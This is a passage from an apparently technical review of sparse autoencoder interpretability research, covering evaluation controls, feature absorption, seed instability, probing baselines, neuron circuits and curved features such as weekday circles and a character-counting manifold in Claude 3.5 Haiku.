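| 1. Representation | The layer carries some information about the feature | A readout does better than a guess made without the layer |
| 2. Accessibility | A stated type of readout recovers the feature's value | The readout's error is small |
| 3. Identification | The method has found the feature's own direction | The direction matches the true one, apart from sign and scale |
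| 4. Functional substitution | The reconstruction can replace the layer's activity | The model behaves the same with the reconstruction in place |
| 5. Causal deployment | The feature affects behaviour by the claimed route | Changing the feature changes the behaviour by that route |
| 6. Mechanistic faithfulness | An account in terms of features describes the computation | It predicts the effects of changes it was not fitted to |

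A dictionary can pass one level and fail a lower one. For example, a dictionary made of a layer's neuron axes, with negative coefficients allowed, rebuilds every pattern exactly and so passes level 4, but it fails level 3 unless each feature has its own neuron. People who call a latent one of the network's own features usually mean that it passes levels 3 and 5, and an interpretability score doesn't test for either.

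### Autoencoders trained on random networks

A score that measures what a network has learned should be lower when the network has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. As a further control, they replaced the input vectors of a trained model with new random noise each time a token appeared, so that no token had a consistent input.

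For each autoencoder, a language model explained 100 latents and then judged whether highlighted tokens activated the latent. In the largest model, scores for the trained and randomized networks overlapped, while scores for the noise control were near chance. The randomized versions of the smallest models scored relatively low, and the gap between trained and randomized networks narrowed as models grew.

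One possible reason is that text is already made of sparse features. Suppose that a token's input vector is **x** = D**z**, where D holds the feature directions and **z** is sparse. A layer with random weights W turns this into

W**x** = (WD)**z**

A random layer's output contains the same sparse features as its input, along new directions, so an autoencoder can find them even though the layer has learned nothing. Simulations by Heap and colleagues suggest that random layers with ReLUs may also make their inputs look sparser. The researchers did not determine which effect matters more in transformers.

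The latents did differ in a way that the score does not measure. Heap's group used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activity spread over different tokens. A latent that responds to only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight has 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose with depth, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties. In the randomized models, it was usually lower and did not rise in this way. The researchers say that autoencoders may capture more from trained networks than from random ones, but they object to using average interpretability scores as evidence of this.

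A test that uses known properties distinguishes trained networks from random ones much better. Shi and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Karvonen and colleagues on a transformer trained to predict chess moves. The best dictionaries scored 0.48 out of 1 for matching individual latents to properties of the board, and 0.85 for rebuilding the board from the most precise latents. For a random transformer, the scores were only 0.11 and 0.01. The dictionaries had therefore captured something the network learned, but linear probes, which scored 0.98 on both tests, recovered much more of it.

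Even the board-rebuilding test needed a control for pieces on their starting squares, which are easy to guess. At the first layer, where probes found little information about the board, the score was 0.52 with those pieces included and 0.01 without them.

### Directions that stay near their random start

Another control leaves the language model unchanged and restricts what the autoencoder can learn. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with 73,728 latents on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. In one version they fixed the decoder directions at random values and trained everything else, and in another they fixed the encoder weights instead. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction could move only while its cosine with its random starting direction was at least 0.8.

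The restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. This score measures how accurately a language model can judge, from a description of a latent, which of 100 texts activate it. Guessing would score about 0.5. For detecting a concept with a single latent, the restricted autoencoders scored 0.69 and the fully trained ones 0.72. For editing facts, the scores were 0.73 and 0.72, respectively. A successful edit might make the model place Paris in Japan while still stating that Parisians speak French.

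A direction held to a minimum cosine of 0.8 with its random start can still change substantially. At that limit, it consists of 0.8 times the start plus 0.6 times a new direction at right angles to it. It can therefore reach a cosine of 0.6 with a feature that was perpendicular to the start, whereas two random directions in this layer's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in magnitude. The soft-frozen result shows that quite inaccurate directions can still do well on the tests, but not that random directions do as well as learned ones.

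The fully fixed decoder is the stricter control, and it did worse on most measures. It explained 58% of the variance, compared with 85% for full training and 79% for the soft-frozen version, and scored between 0.57 and 0.62 on editing. But in one comparison it matched full training at detecting concepts with a single latent, with a score of 0.70. Korznikov and colleagues point out that with tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance.

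Shi and colleagues note that the encoder or decoder that was not fixed still learned, as did the thresholds. With five latents instead of one, the restricted autoencoders fell 3–8% behind on detecting concepts. The fact-editing test is informative only at the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, because scores at the other two sites tested were about 0.5 with or without the restrictions. Makelov and colleagues tried to control which of two names GPT-2 small predicted by editing only a few latents, and found that a dictionary with random decoder directions did much worse than trained ones.

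Korznikov's group presents the results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, and the evidence supports no more than that. A trained dictionary that scores 0.90 for interpretability may have found the network's features, but the score cannot establish this, because a dictionary can score almost as high without accurate directions.

### Recovery of known features

Artificial data allow a direct test of level 3, because the researcher chooses the true directions. Earlier tests typically used about twice as many directions as dimensions. Korznikov and colleagues used 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, a ratio of 32, with 20 features active on average. Each autoencoder had 3,200 latents and the correct sparsity target. A feature counted as recovered if its cosine similarity with some latent was above 0.8.

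When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered only three of the 3,200, although it explained about 67% of the variance. When some features were much rarer than others, as seems likely in language, every design explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common.

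This test is close to the limit set by compressed sensing. With *k* = 20 active features out of *d* = 3,200, *k* log(*d*/*k*) is about 100, which is the number of dimensions here, and decoding usually needs a few times that many. TopK still found the directions when the features were equally common, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the failures. A method can sometimes learn a dictionary from data that is too dense to decode, as Lewicki and Sejnowski had found with three sources in two channels.

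*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) used an easier ratio, with 256 features in 64 dimensions and at most about eight active on average. In some of the data, certain "child" features occurred only with a "parent", as "dog" occurs only with "animal". In theory, the best dictionary will merge such pairs. Plascencia trained 3,300 autoencoders across 165 combinations of nesting, penalty and dictionary size, and another 200 with a slower optimization procedure.

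None of the 3,300 dictionaries recovered all the features, though a third could not have done so because they had only 128 latents. None contained a latent that met the definition of a merged pair. In the slower runs, reconstruction was nearly perfect, but the median cosine between a feature and its closest latent was only about 0.5 to 0.7, below the 0.95 required for recovery.

The codes were far from sparse. In the setting where the 256 latents best matched the features, an average input contained only about six features but activated about 115 latents. Exact reconstruction in 64 dimensions never requires more than 64 active directions, so accurate reconstruction with 115 is no evidence that any of them matches a feature.

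Plascencia tested only the plain ReLU autoencoder, and TopK would rule out such dense codes by design. The penalties were also small, since even the largest would lower a lone feature's activity by only 0.01, when the features had strengths between 1 and 2. But the second-largest penalty gave better directions than the largest, and doubling the training time at that setting made almost no difference. By contrast, Heap and colleagues repeated an earlier test by Sharkey's group and found nearly perfect recovery over a range of penalties. Plain autoencoders can therefore recover a dictionary under some conditions, but good reconstruction doesn't show whether those conditions hold.

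Comparisons between networks give more favourable evidence. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, simulated pairs of networks that store the same *n* features along different random directions in *m* units. When *m* is much smaller than *n*, standard measures of similarity between the two networks fall to about *m*/*n*, or about 0.1 for networks with 100 units and the same 1,000 features. Comparing the networks' SAE latents restored part of the missing similarity, although the autoencoders were not given the true features.

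In pretrained vision and language models, Liu and colleagues also found more similarity between models' SAE latents than between their raw activations. This would follow if SAEs undo superposition. The result is weaker evidence about what the networks compute, because the models process the same inputs and the experiments with random transformers show that latents can reflect structure in the input.

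### Different seeds

Two autoencoders trained on the same activations should find the same latents if those latents are the network's own features. Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that autoencoders with different seeds, which set their random starting weights, learn different features. One reason might be that decoder directions can stay near their random start while the loss levels off, as Korznikov's group observed.

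The amount of disagreement varies between studies. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment by Leask and colleagues with two dictionaries of 3,072 latents, in which 94% of the latents in one had a counterpart in the other with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. This threshold is fairly low, since at a cosine of 0.7 each direction has about half of its squared length at right angles to the other.

Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each latent was to have a close match in another run. The stable latents carried most of the information that mattered for reconstruction and for the model's predictions. The unstable ones mostly responded to rare surface forms of words and had little effect individually, but as a group they lay in a smaller subspace that did reappear from run to run.

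This could happen for the same reason that principal component analysis cannot separate two perpendicular features that vary equally. Someone studying one run could then learn something true about the subspace while naming directions that another run would not find.

Agreement between runs can also be misleading. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) examined a design reputed to be stable and found that its runs agreed because they all started from the same directions. With independent starts, the design had no advantage. Even truly stable latents may be wrong if the training objective biases every run in the same way.

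### Splitting and absorption

Two such biases are splitting, where several latents each represent part of one feature, and absorption, where a specific latent takes over part of a general latent's role.

Some splits reflect real differences in the input, as with the base64 latents that Bricken's group found. But splitting can also lower the training loss when there are no further differences to find. According to Shi and colleagues, Makelov's group generated data from two round clusters in 100 dimensions. For penalty weights up to about 7, a dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two. The extra latents presumably helped by fitting the scatter within each cluster. In GPT-2 small, Makelov's group found that a property with only two values was spread over at least ten latents, each active on a small set of prompts with no obvious theme.

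Chanin and colleagues described absorption in 2024 with the example of words that begin with a given letter. Suppose a model represents "begins with S" by a unit vector **w**₁ and "is the word *short*" by a perpendicular unit vector **w**₂. Most S-words produce **w**₁, while "short" produces **w**₁ + **w**₂. A correct dictionary has one latent for each feature, and both are active on "short", so the sparsity penalty for that word is 2 before weighting.

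Now change the first latent's encoder weights to **w**₁ − δ**w**₂ and the second latent's decoder direction to **w**₂ + δ**w**₁, with δ between 0 and 1. On "short", the latents' activities are 1 − δ and 1, and the decoder returns

(1 − δ)**w**₁ + (**w**₂ + δ**w**₁) = **w**₁ + **w**₂

The reconstruction is exact for every δ, but the penalty falls to 2 − δ. At δ = 1, the S latent does not activate on "short", and the other latent supplies both features. Fixing the second direction's length at 1 raises the penalty at δ = 1 only to 1.41, as in the earlier example of dogs and animals. Each small step away from the correct dictionary lowers the loss, so training can move steadily towards the wrong one. The two features are perpendicular, so this does not require superposition.

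Chanin's group found this pattern in Gemma-2-2B. One latent activated on most words beginning with S but did not activate on "short", which had its own latent. Removing the "short" latent lowered the model's score for the correct letter, relative to the average for other letters, by more than 6, while removing any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. The effect disappeared when the researchers first removed only the part of the "short" latent's direction that lay along a linear probe for the letter, which shows that this latent carried the information that the word begins with S.

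Across many dictionaries, average absorption rates reached about 0.35 and rose as dictionaries became wider and sparser. These rates depend on three thresholds chosen by hand and cover only spelling. Still, absorption may help explain why many latents with good descriptions are inactive on texts that fit those descriptions.

Conversely, a dictionary with too few latents for the features can reduce its error by merging features that often occur together, which Chanin and colleagues call hedging. Allowing too few latents to be active on each input also encourages merging. A merged latent is not always a mistake, because the network may merge the features itself, as the toy models of superposition sometimes do with correlated features.

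### Matryoshka and other repairs

Bussmann and colleagues designed the Matryoshka autoencoder in 2025 to reduce absorption. It arranges its latents in nested groups, such as the first 1,000, the first 4,000 and the first 16,000, and trains each group to reconstruct the activation on its own. General features tend to end up in the smallest group because they help reconstruct the most inputs.

In the spelling example, suppose the smallest group contains only the S latent, with its direction fixed along **w**₁. If the latent is active on "short", the group reconstructs **w**₁ but misses **w**₂, so the squared error is 1. If absorption has made the latent silent, the error is 2. Absorption therefore adds 1 to the reconstruction error and reduces the sparsity term by only 0.59 times the penalty's weight, so it now lowers the total loss only if that weight is above about 1.7.

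SAEBench, a 2025 benchmark, compared more than 200 dictionaries of seven designs. Increasing the dictionary from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents worsened absorption in every design except Matryoshka, which led on five of the eight measures at the larger size. According to Shi and colleagues, Chanin's 2026 audit casts doubt on two of those measures. On one, a dictionary made from true features ranked below 11 of 35 trained dictionaries. The audit did not test the absorption measure.

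Matryoshka training is meant to help when features form a hierarchy, but it imposes a hierarchy whether or not the model has one. It gave no clear advantage on board-game models with known properties, and it recovered only 0.03% of the equally common, independent features in Korznikov's artificial data.

The matching-pursuit autoencoder of Costa and colleagues produces another kind of hierarchy. On handwritten digits, the elements it selected first looked like whole digits, and later ones added individual pen strokes. But in a 2026 benchmark with 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions, encoders of this type recovered the known features poorly even though they reconstructed the data well. They used the overlaps between the true feature directions to reduce the reconstruction error.

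### No canonical dictionary

If larger dictionaries only added detail to smaller ones, a researcher could choose the level of detail to suit the question. In 2025, Leask and colleagues tested the stronger idea that SAEs find canonical units, a unique and complete set of features that cannot be divided further.

One test of whether a dictionary is complete added latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one trained on the same activations. Adding all the latents that were unlike any in the smaller dictionary reduced its squared reconstruction error by about 10%, so the smaller dictionary had missed information.

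To test whether latents divide further, Leask's group trained a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 latents. The second autoencoder had only 2,304 latents and used about four for each direction, yet it explained 55% of the variance in the directions. The group interpreted many of the original latents as combinations of simpler concepts, which the sparsity penalty would encourage.

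This is good evidence against treating every latent as an indivisible unit, but it doesn't show that the simpler concepts are the network's units. The second autoencoder has the same biases as the first and left 45% of the variance unexplained. The researchers also applied it to weights without testing its directions on the model's behaviour.

In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues tried decomposing a network's weights instead of its activations. Their method looks for simple components that add up to the weights, most of which the network doesn't need for any given input. In a language model of about 67 million parameters, they varied the number of available components eightfold, and the number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000. In the transcoders they compared, the number of active latents grew with the size of the dictionary. The stable count suggests that the components split less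 than the latents. But the researchers also found combinations of supposedly unimportant components whose removal drastically changed the output.

### What the dictionary leaves out

The difference between an activation and its reconstruction is the dictionary's error, sometimes called "dark matter". Engels and colleagues (2025) studied how it shrinks in Gemma 2 9B. For a dictionary of *D* latents, they fitted the unexplained share of the variance as

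0.186 + 2.708 *D*^(−0.317)

The curve puts unexplained variance at 31% for 16,384 latents and 22% for about a million, with a lower limit of 18.6%. That limit comes from extending the curve beyond the measured sizes, so it doesn't prove that some of the variance is impossible to explain. The features might also be curved, or some of the activity might not be sparse.

Engels and colleagues could predict part of the SAE error from the activation with a linear map (the average R² over the units ranged from 0.15 to 0.72), so the error is not just noise. They could predict its squared size much better, with an R² of 0.70 to 0.95. Larger dictionaries also tended to have large errors on the same tokens as smaller ones, so something about those tokens is consistently hard for SAEs to represent.

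The variance a dictionary leaves unexplained is a poor measure of how much of the model's behaviour it fails to explain. Braun and colleagues (2024) found that an ordinary dictionary had 593 latents clustered around one high-variance direction. Scrambling the activity along that direction at positions after the first token barely changed the model's output. Autoencoders trained to preserve both the output and the activations in later layers used two latents for the same direction.

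Small parts of an activation can also have large effects. In 2026, Gurnee and colleagues used a model's sensitivity to its own activations to find directions that affect which tokens it produces. The part of a concept's vector along a few of these directions typically accounted for 6–7% of the vector's variance. Swapping this part for another concept's put the other concept among the model's five most likely outputs in 59% of trials, while swapping the rest of the vector did so in 5%. The model is proprietary, and Shi and colleagues found no independent replication.

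Circuit studies add back everything the latents missed as "error nodes." The transcoder-based replacement for a model reproduces the original output exactly on a given prompt only because of these nodes. This supports substitution (level 4) without showing that the latents account for the computation (level 6). In an 18-layer model with 10 million transcoder latents, 39% of the influence from input to output, weighted by strength, passed through error nodes. Anthropic's researchers judged the results satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

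### Probing and steering against simple methods

Even an imperfect dictionary might be useful. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAE latents help to detect a property in a model's activations. The natural baseline is logistic regression on the raw activations, a linear probe that estimates a probability. Latents are calculated from those activations, so they contain no information that the activations lack. But a probe that uses a few well-chosen latents might need fewer examples or cope better with bad ones.

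Kantamneni's group tested probes on latents using scarce data, unequal classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. In all four conditions, these probes did worse on average than logistic regression, although they did better on some datasets. Adding latents to a set of ordinary probes did not consistently help either. Google DeepMind's interpretability team also published negative results on practical tasks in 2025.

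Results for steering were similar. Wu and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs with prompting, further training, probes, and difference-in-means directions, which point from the average activation on texts without a concept to the average on texts with it. The SAE methods were not competitive at either steering or concept detection. However, Makelov (2024) reported that SAEs matched supervised features for steering when the task was to predict which of two names comes next. Such comparisons also depend on which latent researchers choose and how strongly they activate it.

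These experiments used concepts that already had names and labelled examples. That favours supervised methods, because a probe can be trained on the exact property being tested, while an autoencoder has to learn it without labels. For a named concept, a simple probe or a prompt is therefore a sensible first thing to try.

An SAE can instead suggest properties that nobody thought to look for, such as the encoded ordinary text that activated one of the base64 latents. A researcher can then collect labelled examples and train a probe, so the dictionary is useful even if its latent is a poor detector. Shi and colleagues also count controlled editing among the successes, since researchers have used it to remove a misleading cue that a model relied on. For these uses, a latent only has to point to something real that further tests can confirm, even if it isn't one of the network's own units.

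### Neurons and latents in circuits

Latents were far easier to explain than neurons in the earlier interpretability ratings. Small circuits have been the main evidence on whether a network's computation also looks simpler when described in terms of latents. Marks and colleagues (2025) traced how Pythia-70M makes verbs agree with their subjects. About 100 latents accounted for most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons accounted for half of it.

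Shi and colleagues note two weaknesses in this result. The circuits that Marks's group interpreted were smaller and scored only 0.21 for how much of the model's behaviour they reproduced. Removing the error nodes in the residual stream also severely disrupted the model, so the readable part of each circuit depended on a part that nobody had interpreted.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that circuits are also sparse in terms of the neurons in a transformer's feedforward layers, and that nobody knows how much SAEs add because recent studies have left out a proper neuron baseline. For example, in 2025 Anthropic's researchers compared their transcoders with neurons selected by how active they were. They did not select neurons with the gradient-based method they used for latents, which estimates each one's effect on the answer. A very active neuron may have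 little effect, so choosing by activity could make neuron circuits look larger than they need to be.

The choice of neurons also matters, because the nonlinearity encourages features to align with feedforward neurons but not with the axes of the residual stream. The 2026 paper suggests that the gated feedforward layers of newer models, which multiply two signals, may let neurons represent more features while staying sparse. If so, results from an older design such as Pythia-70M may overstate how much dictionaries help in current models.

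Counting nodes is also an uneven way to compare circuits. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes a set-up for Gemma-2-2B, which has 239,616 feedforward neurons. Only latents whose activity changes when the prompt changes can enter the circuit, and there are between about 10,700 and 31,100 of these on a single example. Each latent is a weighted combination of up to 2,304 residual-stream units, so a circuit of latents can have fewer nodes than a circuit of neurons without being a shorter description of the network. The set-up also holds the SAE error at its value for the original prompt, so the circuit cannot include any change carried by the error.

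If neurons do give circuits as small as those built from dictionary latents under a fair comparison, one of the main reasons for thinking that networks compute with something like those latents would no longer hold. Dictionaries could still better describe what a layer represents, since a sparse set of neurons may contain many with mixed meanings. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* acknowledges that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and calls for better ways to group neurons and describe them automatically.

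## Features that are not single directions

Circuits built from neurons and circuits built from dictionary latents both represent a layer's activity as a sum of fixed directions in activation space, each multiplied by one number. Each neuron or latent is one of these directions, so comparing the two kinds of circuit doesn't test whether a single direction is the right unit of analysis.

A single direction suits a property that is either absent or present to some degree, but the day of the week is not such a property. A network could place the days around a circle, giving day *t* the coordinates (cos 2πt/7, sin 2πt/7) in some plane. This uses two directions, but the coordinates along them are not independent because their squares always add up to 1. The first coordinate is also the same for day 1 and day 6, so the second is needed to tell them apart.

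### Circles for days and months

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, defined when a feature needs more than one dimension. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its axes splits it into parts that either vary independently or are never active together. Latitude and longitude could be independent parts, and dog breeds could be parts that are never active together. A circle is irreducible because, however the axes are rotated, knowing one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other. Real activations never fit the definition exactly, so the group measured how closely they fit it.

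To find candidate multi-dimensional features, they clustered SAE latents by the cosine between their decoder directions. They expected a large dictionary to contain many latents pointing in different directions within a circle's plane, because the sparsity penalty discourages an SAE from using two latents for every point on the circle. They then rebuilt activations from one cluster at a time and examined the resulting points. In GPT-2, they found circles for days of the week, months of the year and years of the twentieth century, which ranked 9th, 28th and 15th respectively among 1,000 clusters on a combined measure of irreducibility. In Mistral 7B, they found circles for days and months. They could interpret few of the other high-ranking clusters, and did not know whether multi-dimensional features are rare or the method misses them.

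"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" tested whether models use their circular representations of weekdays and months by giving them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly. GPT-2 also has these circles but answered only 8 weekday questions and 10 month questions correctly, so a model can have the circles without being able to do the task.

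The group trained a linear map from the activation at the day's token to the day's position on a circle. They then changed that position to another day's and set the rest of the activation to its average. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. When they tested points across the plane in Mistral, the answer varied with the angle. The plane of the circle therefore contains enough information for the model to identify the day in the question, but this does not show how the model adds two days to it.

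Small networks trained only on modular arithmetic can add by rotating around a circle. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B, when asked for the month six months after August, instead calculates 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. When they copied part of the activation from month questions into ordinary addition prompts, the model gave the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers exactly 100 too large as matches. It also represented sums of 3 and 15 differently, although both mean March. The model represents these sums on circles too, but with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers. It uses a circle of months for the input and later the answer, but adds using other multi-dimensional features.

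### Seven states or a continuous ring?

Engels's group also noticed that "very early on Monday" moved Monday's position in Mistral towards Sunday, as if the circle represented continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether positions between days have any meaning. In Llama-3.1-8B, stating an hour moved a day's position by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move outside the plane of the circle changed the prediction by one to two hours.

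When prompts expressed uncertainty between two days, such as "usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the position mostly moved towards the centre of the circle, along the line for one of the days, so these prompts did not fill the gaps between days either. When the researchers steered the activation steadily around the circle at layer 2, the output changed in steps, slowly near each day and quickly between days. The same steering at layer 28 changed the output smoothly, but steering that late in the model acts almost directly on the output.

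Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle. Part of the step pattern came from the model's scores for the names of the days, and the researchers caution that low sensitivity may not reliably identify the states a model normally occupies. Days are also discrete, so a quantity with many possible values gives a better test of whether models have curved features.

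### How a model counts characters

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published by Anthropic in October 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. A manifold is a smooth curve or surface in activation space. The model receives tokens instead of characters, so it has to compute how many characters the current line contains. It also has to infer the maximum from earlier lines and determine whether the next word fits. If a 50-character line already contains 42 characters, there is room for "tin" but not for "aluminum", which takes nine characters with the space before it.

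The researchers rewrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged the activity in layer 2 over all tokens with the same character count. The 150 averages form a twisting curve, and six principal components capture 95% of their variance. In a dictionary of 10 million latents, ten varied with the count. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, and the ranges grew wider at higher counts. Two were usually active at once. Reconstructions from these ten latents followed the curve closely, with slight kinks near each latent's direction.

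Removing the six dimensions greatly increased the loss only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the average activity for one count with the average for another changed whether the model broke the line, even when the team altered only the six dimensions.

The curve helps the model compare the count with the line width. An attention head compares two vectors by a dot product. If the model stored the count *c* and the width *w* as single numbers along one direction, the dot product would be proportional to *cw*, which keeps growing with both and has no peak where they are close. If they were instead angles *a* and *b* on a circle, the dot product would be

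cos a cos b + sin a sin b = cos(a − b)

The dot product of two points on circles of fixed size is largest when their angles match, and rotating one circle moves the peak to any chosen difference. The curve in Claude is more complicated, but some attention heads use it in a similar way. Before a head's transformation, the vectors for a character count and an equal line width have a cosine of at most about 0.25. Afterwards, each count lines up with a slightly larger width, with a cosine close to 1. The head therefore attends to the previous line break when the line is nearly full.

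One such attention head could not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, so the model combines several heads with different offsets. Near the output, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word lie in almost perpendicular subspaces, so a flat surface can separate words that fit on the line from words that do not.

A curve also gives finer resolution than a straight line, on which 150 clearly separated points would need vectors of very different lengths. A curve in several dimensions can separate them at similar lengths. Packing the points into only six dimensions also causes what the team calls ringing, in which the cosine between the vectors for two counts falls below zero as the counts move apart and then becomes positive again.

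The team used this account to look for a way to mislead the model. Some of the counting heads also attend to "@@", which marks positions in listings of code changes. Inserting "@@" into ordinary prose disrupted the model's line-break prediction, while most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect. The evidence for this curved feature is more thorough than the evidence for weekdays, but it comes from one task in one proprietary model.

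### Likeness to the units of 1986

The ten latents resemble the coarse coding of Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, in which units with broad, overlapping ranges together specify a value that none specifies alone. Gurnee and colleagues themselves compare the latents with place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular place.

Unlike the 1986 units, which were on or off, the latents have graded activities, so the relative strengths of two neighbours can indicate a count between them. Broad tuning gave the on-off units no advantage for a single continuous quantity such as a character count. Ten on-off units, each active over one range, have 20 edges in total, so they can form at most 21 patterns along the line, too few to distinguish 150 counts.

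The latents also differ from the 1986 units in belonging to a dictionary trained afterwards rather than to the network itself. The model's own activity is a point near the curve, spread over many units. Each token has its own vector, which has to represent only one current count, so the model also avoids the trouble coarse codes have with two nearby dots.

### One circle, many latents

Suppose a feature can take any position on a circle of radius 1, with all positions equally common, and a dictionary has to rebuild each point exactly with non-negative coefficients. Four latents of length 1, at right angles, are enough. A point halfway between two of them needs 0.71 of each, so its sparsity penalty is 1.41, and the average over the circle is 1.27. With 12 evenly spaced latents, the average falls to 1.02, and with 36 it falls to 1.003. Adding more latents keeps lowering the average towards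 1, so no finite number is optimal. If only seven points on the circle ever occur, however, seven latents bring the penalty to exactly 1, and adding more does not lower it further.

The number of latents is therefore a poor count of features when some features are curved. The character count is a single quantity, but it lies in about six dimensions and has ten latents. Counting it as ten features would be as misleading as counting every distinction produced by feature splitting as a separate feature. Rotating all 12 latents in the example by 10° also gives an equally good dictionary, so two training runs could divide the same circle differently.

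Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent a curve.

| Outcome | Latents active along the curve | Pairs of latents |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | The same small group everywhere | Active together |
| Shattering | Different ones on each stretch | Rarely active together |
| Dilution | Many redundant, overlapping ones | Some of each |

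In artificial data with known curves and surfaces, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) moved from shattering to capture to dilution as the number of active latents increased. In layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, the five SAE designs tested mostly diluted the curves, and a good reconstruction needed many more latents than a curve had dimensions. For calendar years, some latents followed the last digit and became active every ten years, while others carried information about the decade.

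Bhalla and colleagues could partly reassemble such curves by finding which latents were active together, after adjusting for how often each was active and for its links with other latents. Similarity between decoder directions, which Engels's group had used, failed to separate latents for colours, days and temperature, though that comparison used only three latents per concept. Bhalla and colleagues also suggest that curves explain why SAEs with different seeds disagree and why steering with one latent is often unreliable. The rotated circle shows how curves could cause these problems, but not how much of either problem they explain.

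### Hierarchies and categories

Features can also depend on one another when one is a special case of another. In *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), Costa and colleagues summarise results by Park and colleagues on how language models represent such features. A general concept and a more specific one under it tend to have perpendicular directions, while the alternatives at one level often form the corners of a flat-sided shape. For example, "animal" might lie along **u**, with "mammal", "bird" and "fish" at the corners of a triangle in a plane perpendicular to **u**. The network's activity for a particular animal is still a sum of directions, but their coefficients are not independent, since every mammal is an animal and no mammal is a fish.

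Costa's group designed their matching-pursuit autoencoder for this arrangement. Each time the encoder selects an element, it subtracts that element's contribution, leaving a remainder perpendicular to the element. This favours perpendicular directions for concepts at different levels, such as "animal" and "dog". The encoder can still handle strong overlap between alternatives at the same level, such as "dog" and "wolf".

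The method was the only design tested that preserved both the overlaps within levels and the separation between levels in artificial hierarchies. In CLIP, it found features shared by images and text that one-pass encoders missed. But the artificial data had the structure the method was built to find, and encoders of this type did poorly in the later benchmark with known features. Each element is also still a single direction, so representing a circle would require several elements.

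### What single directions can still do

Curved features require only a modest change to the additive model. Engels and colleagues replace each single number with a short list of numbers, **f**ᵢ, and each direction with a matrix Vᵢ that holds several:

**h** = V₁**f**₁ + V₂**f**₂ + …

They still call such features linear, in the sense that each lies in a flat subspace of a few dimensions. A code that no linear readout could decode would depart further from linearity. *From Flat to Hierarchical* cites one example, the "onion-like" codes that Csordás and colleagues found in a simple copying task.

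Single directions remain useful even where a feature is curved. A linear probe predicted Claude's character count with an R² of 0.985, and steering from one day to another requires only the difference between two average activations. Gurnee and colleagues regard the ten latents and the curve as two descriptions of the same thing. They found the curve only after the latents, because their first probes had looked for the wrong quantities. They object to using latents alone because this needlessly complicates the description, since a single rotation of the curve becomes many separate interactions between latents.

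Steering along a single direction works less well over longer distances. If the seven days of the week lie on a circle, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is only 0.22 of a radius from the centre, so steering there moves the activity far from the position of any day.

### Telling one curve from many features

A plot of a circle or curve is not enough to show that a feature is continuous. Correlations in training data can also produce circular arrangements, as Gupta and colleagues note. The combined strengths of neighbouring latents would be more informative. If the latents represent separate features, some texts should contain one, some the other and some both, in unrelated strengths, so the points for these texts should spread over the region between the two directions. If the latents represent parts of one curved feature, the strength of one should greatly restrict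 the strength of the other, and the points should stay near the curve apart from changes in overall size.

If a feature is continuous, activations should also fill the gaps between latents. Activations for weekdays fail this test. The 150 average activations for character counts form a curve that looks continuous, but averages can hide clusters, so the test requires activations from individual tokens.

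An intervention at an intermediate point on the curve should produce intermediate behaviour, and researchers should make it early enough that later layers can still respond in steps. A transformation fitted to one part of the curve should also predict the model's behaviour on the rest. The weights of the line-counting heads work this way, since the same matrix pairs counts across the range with slightly larger widths. Ten unrelated features could in principle have weights that produced the same pattern, but there would be no reason to expect it from separate features.
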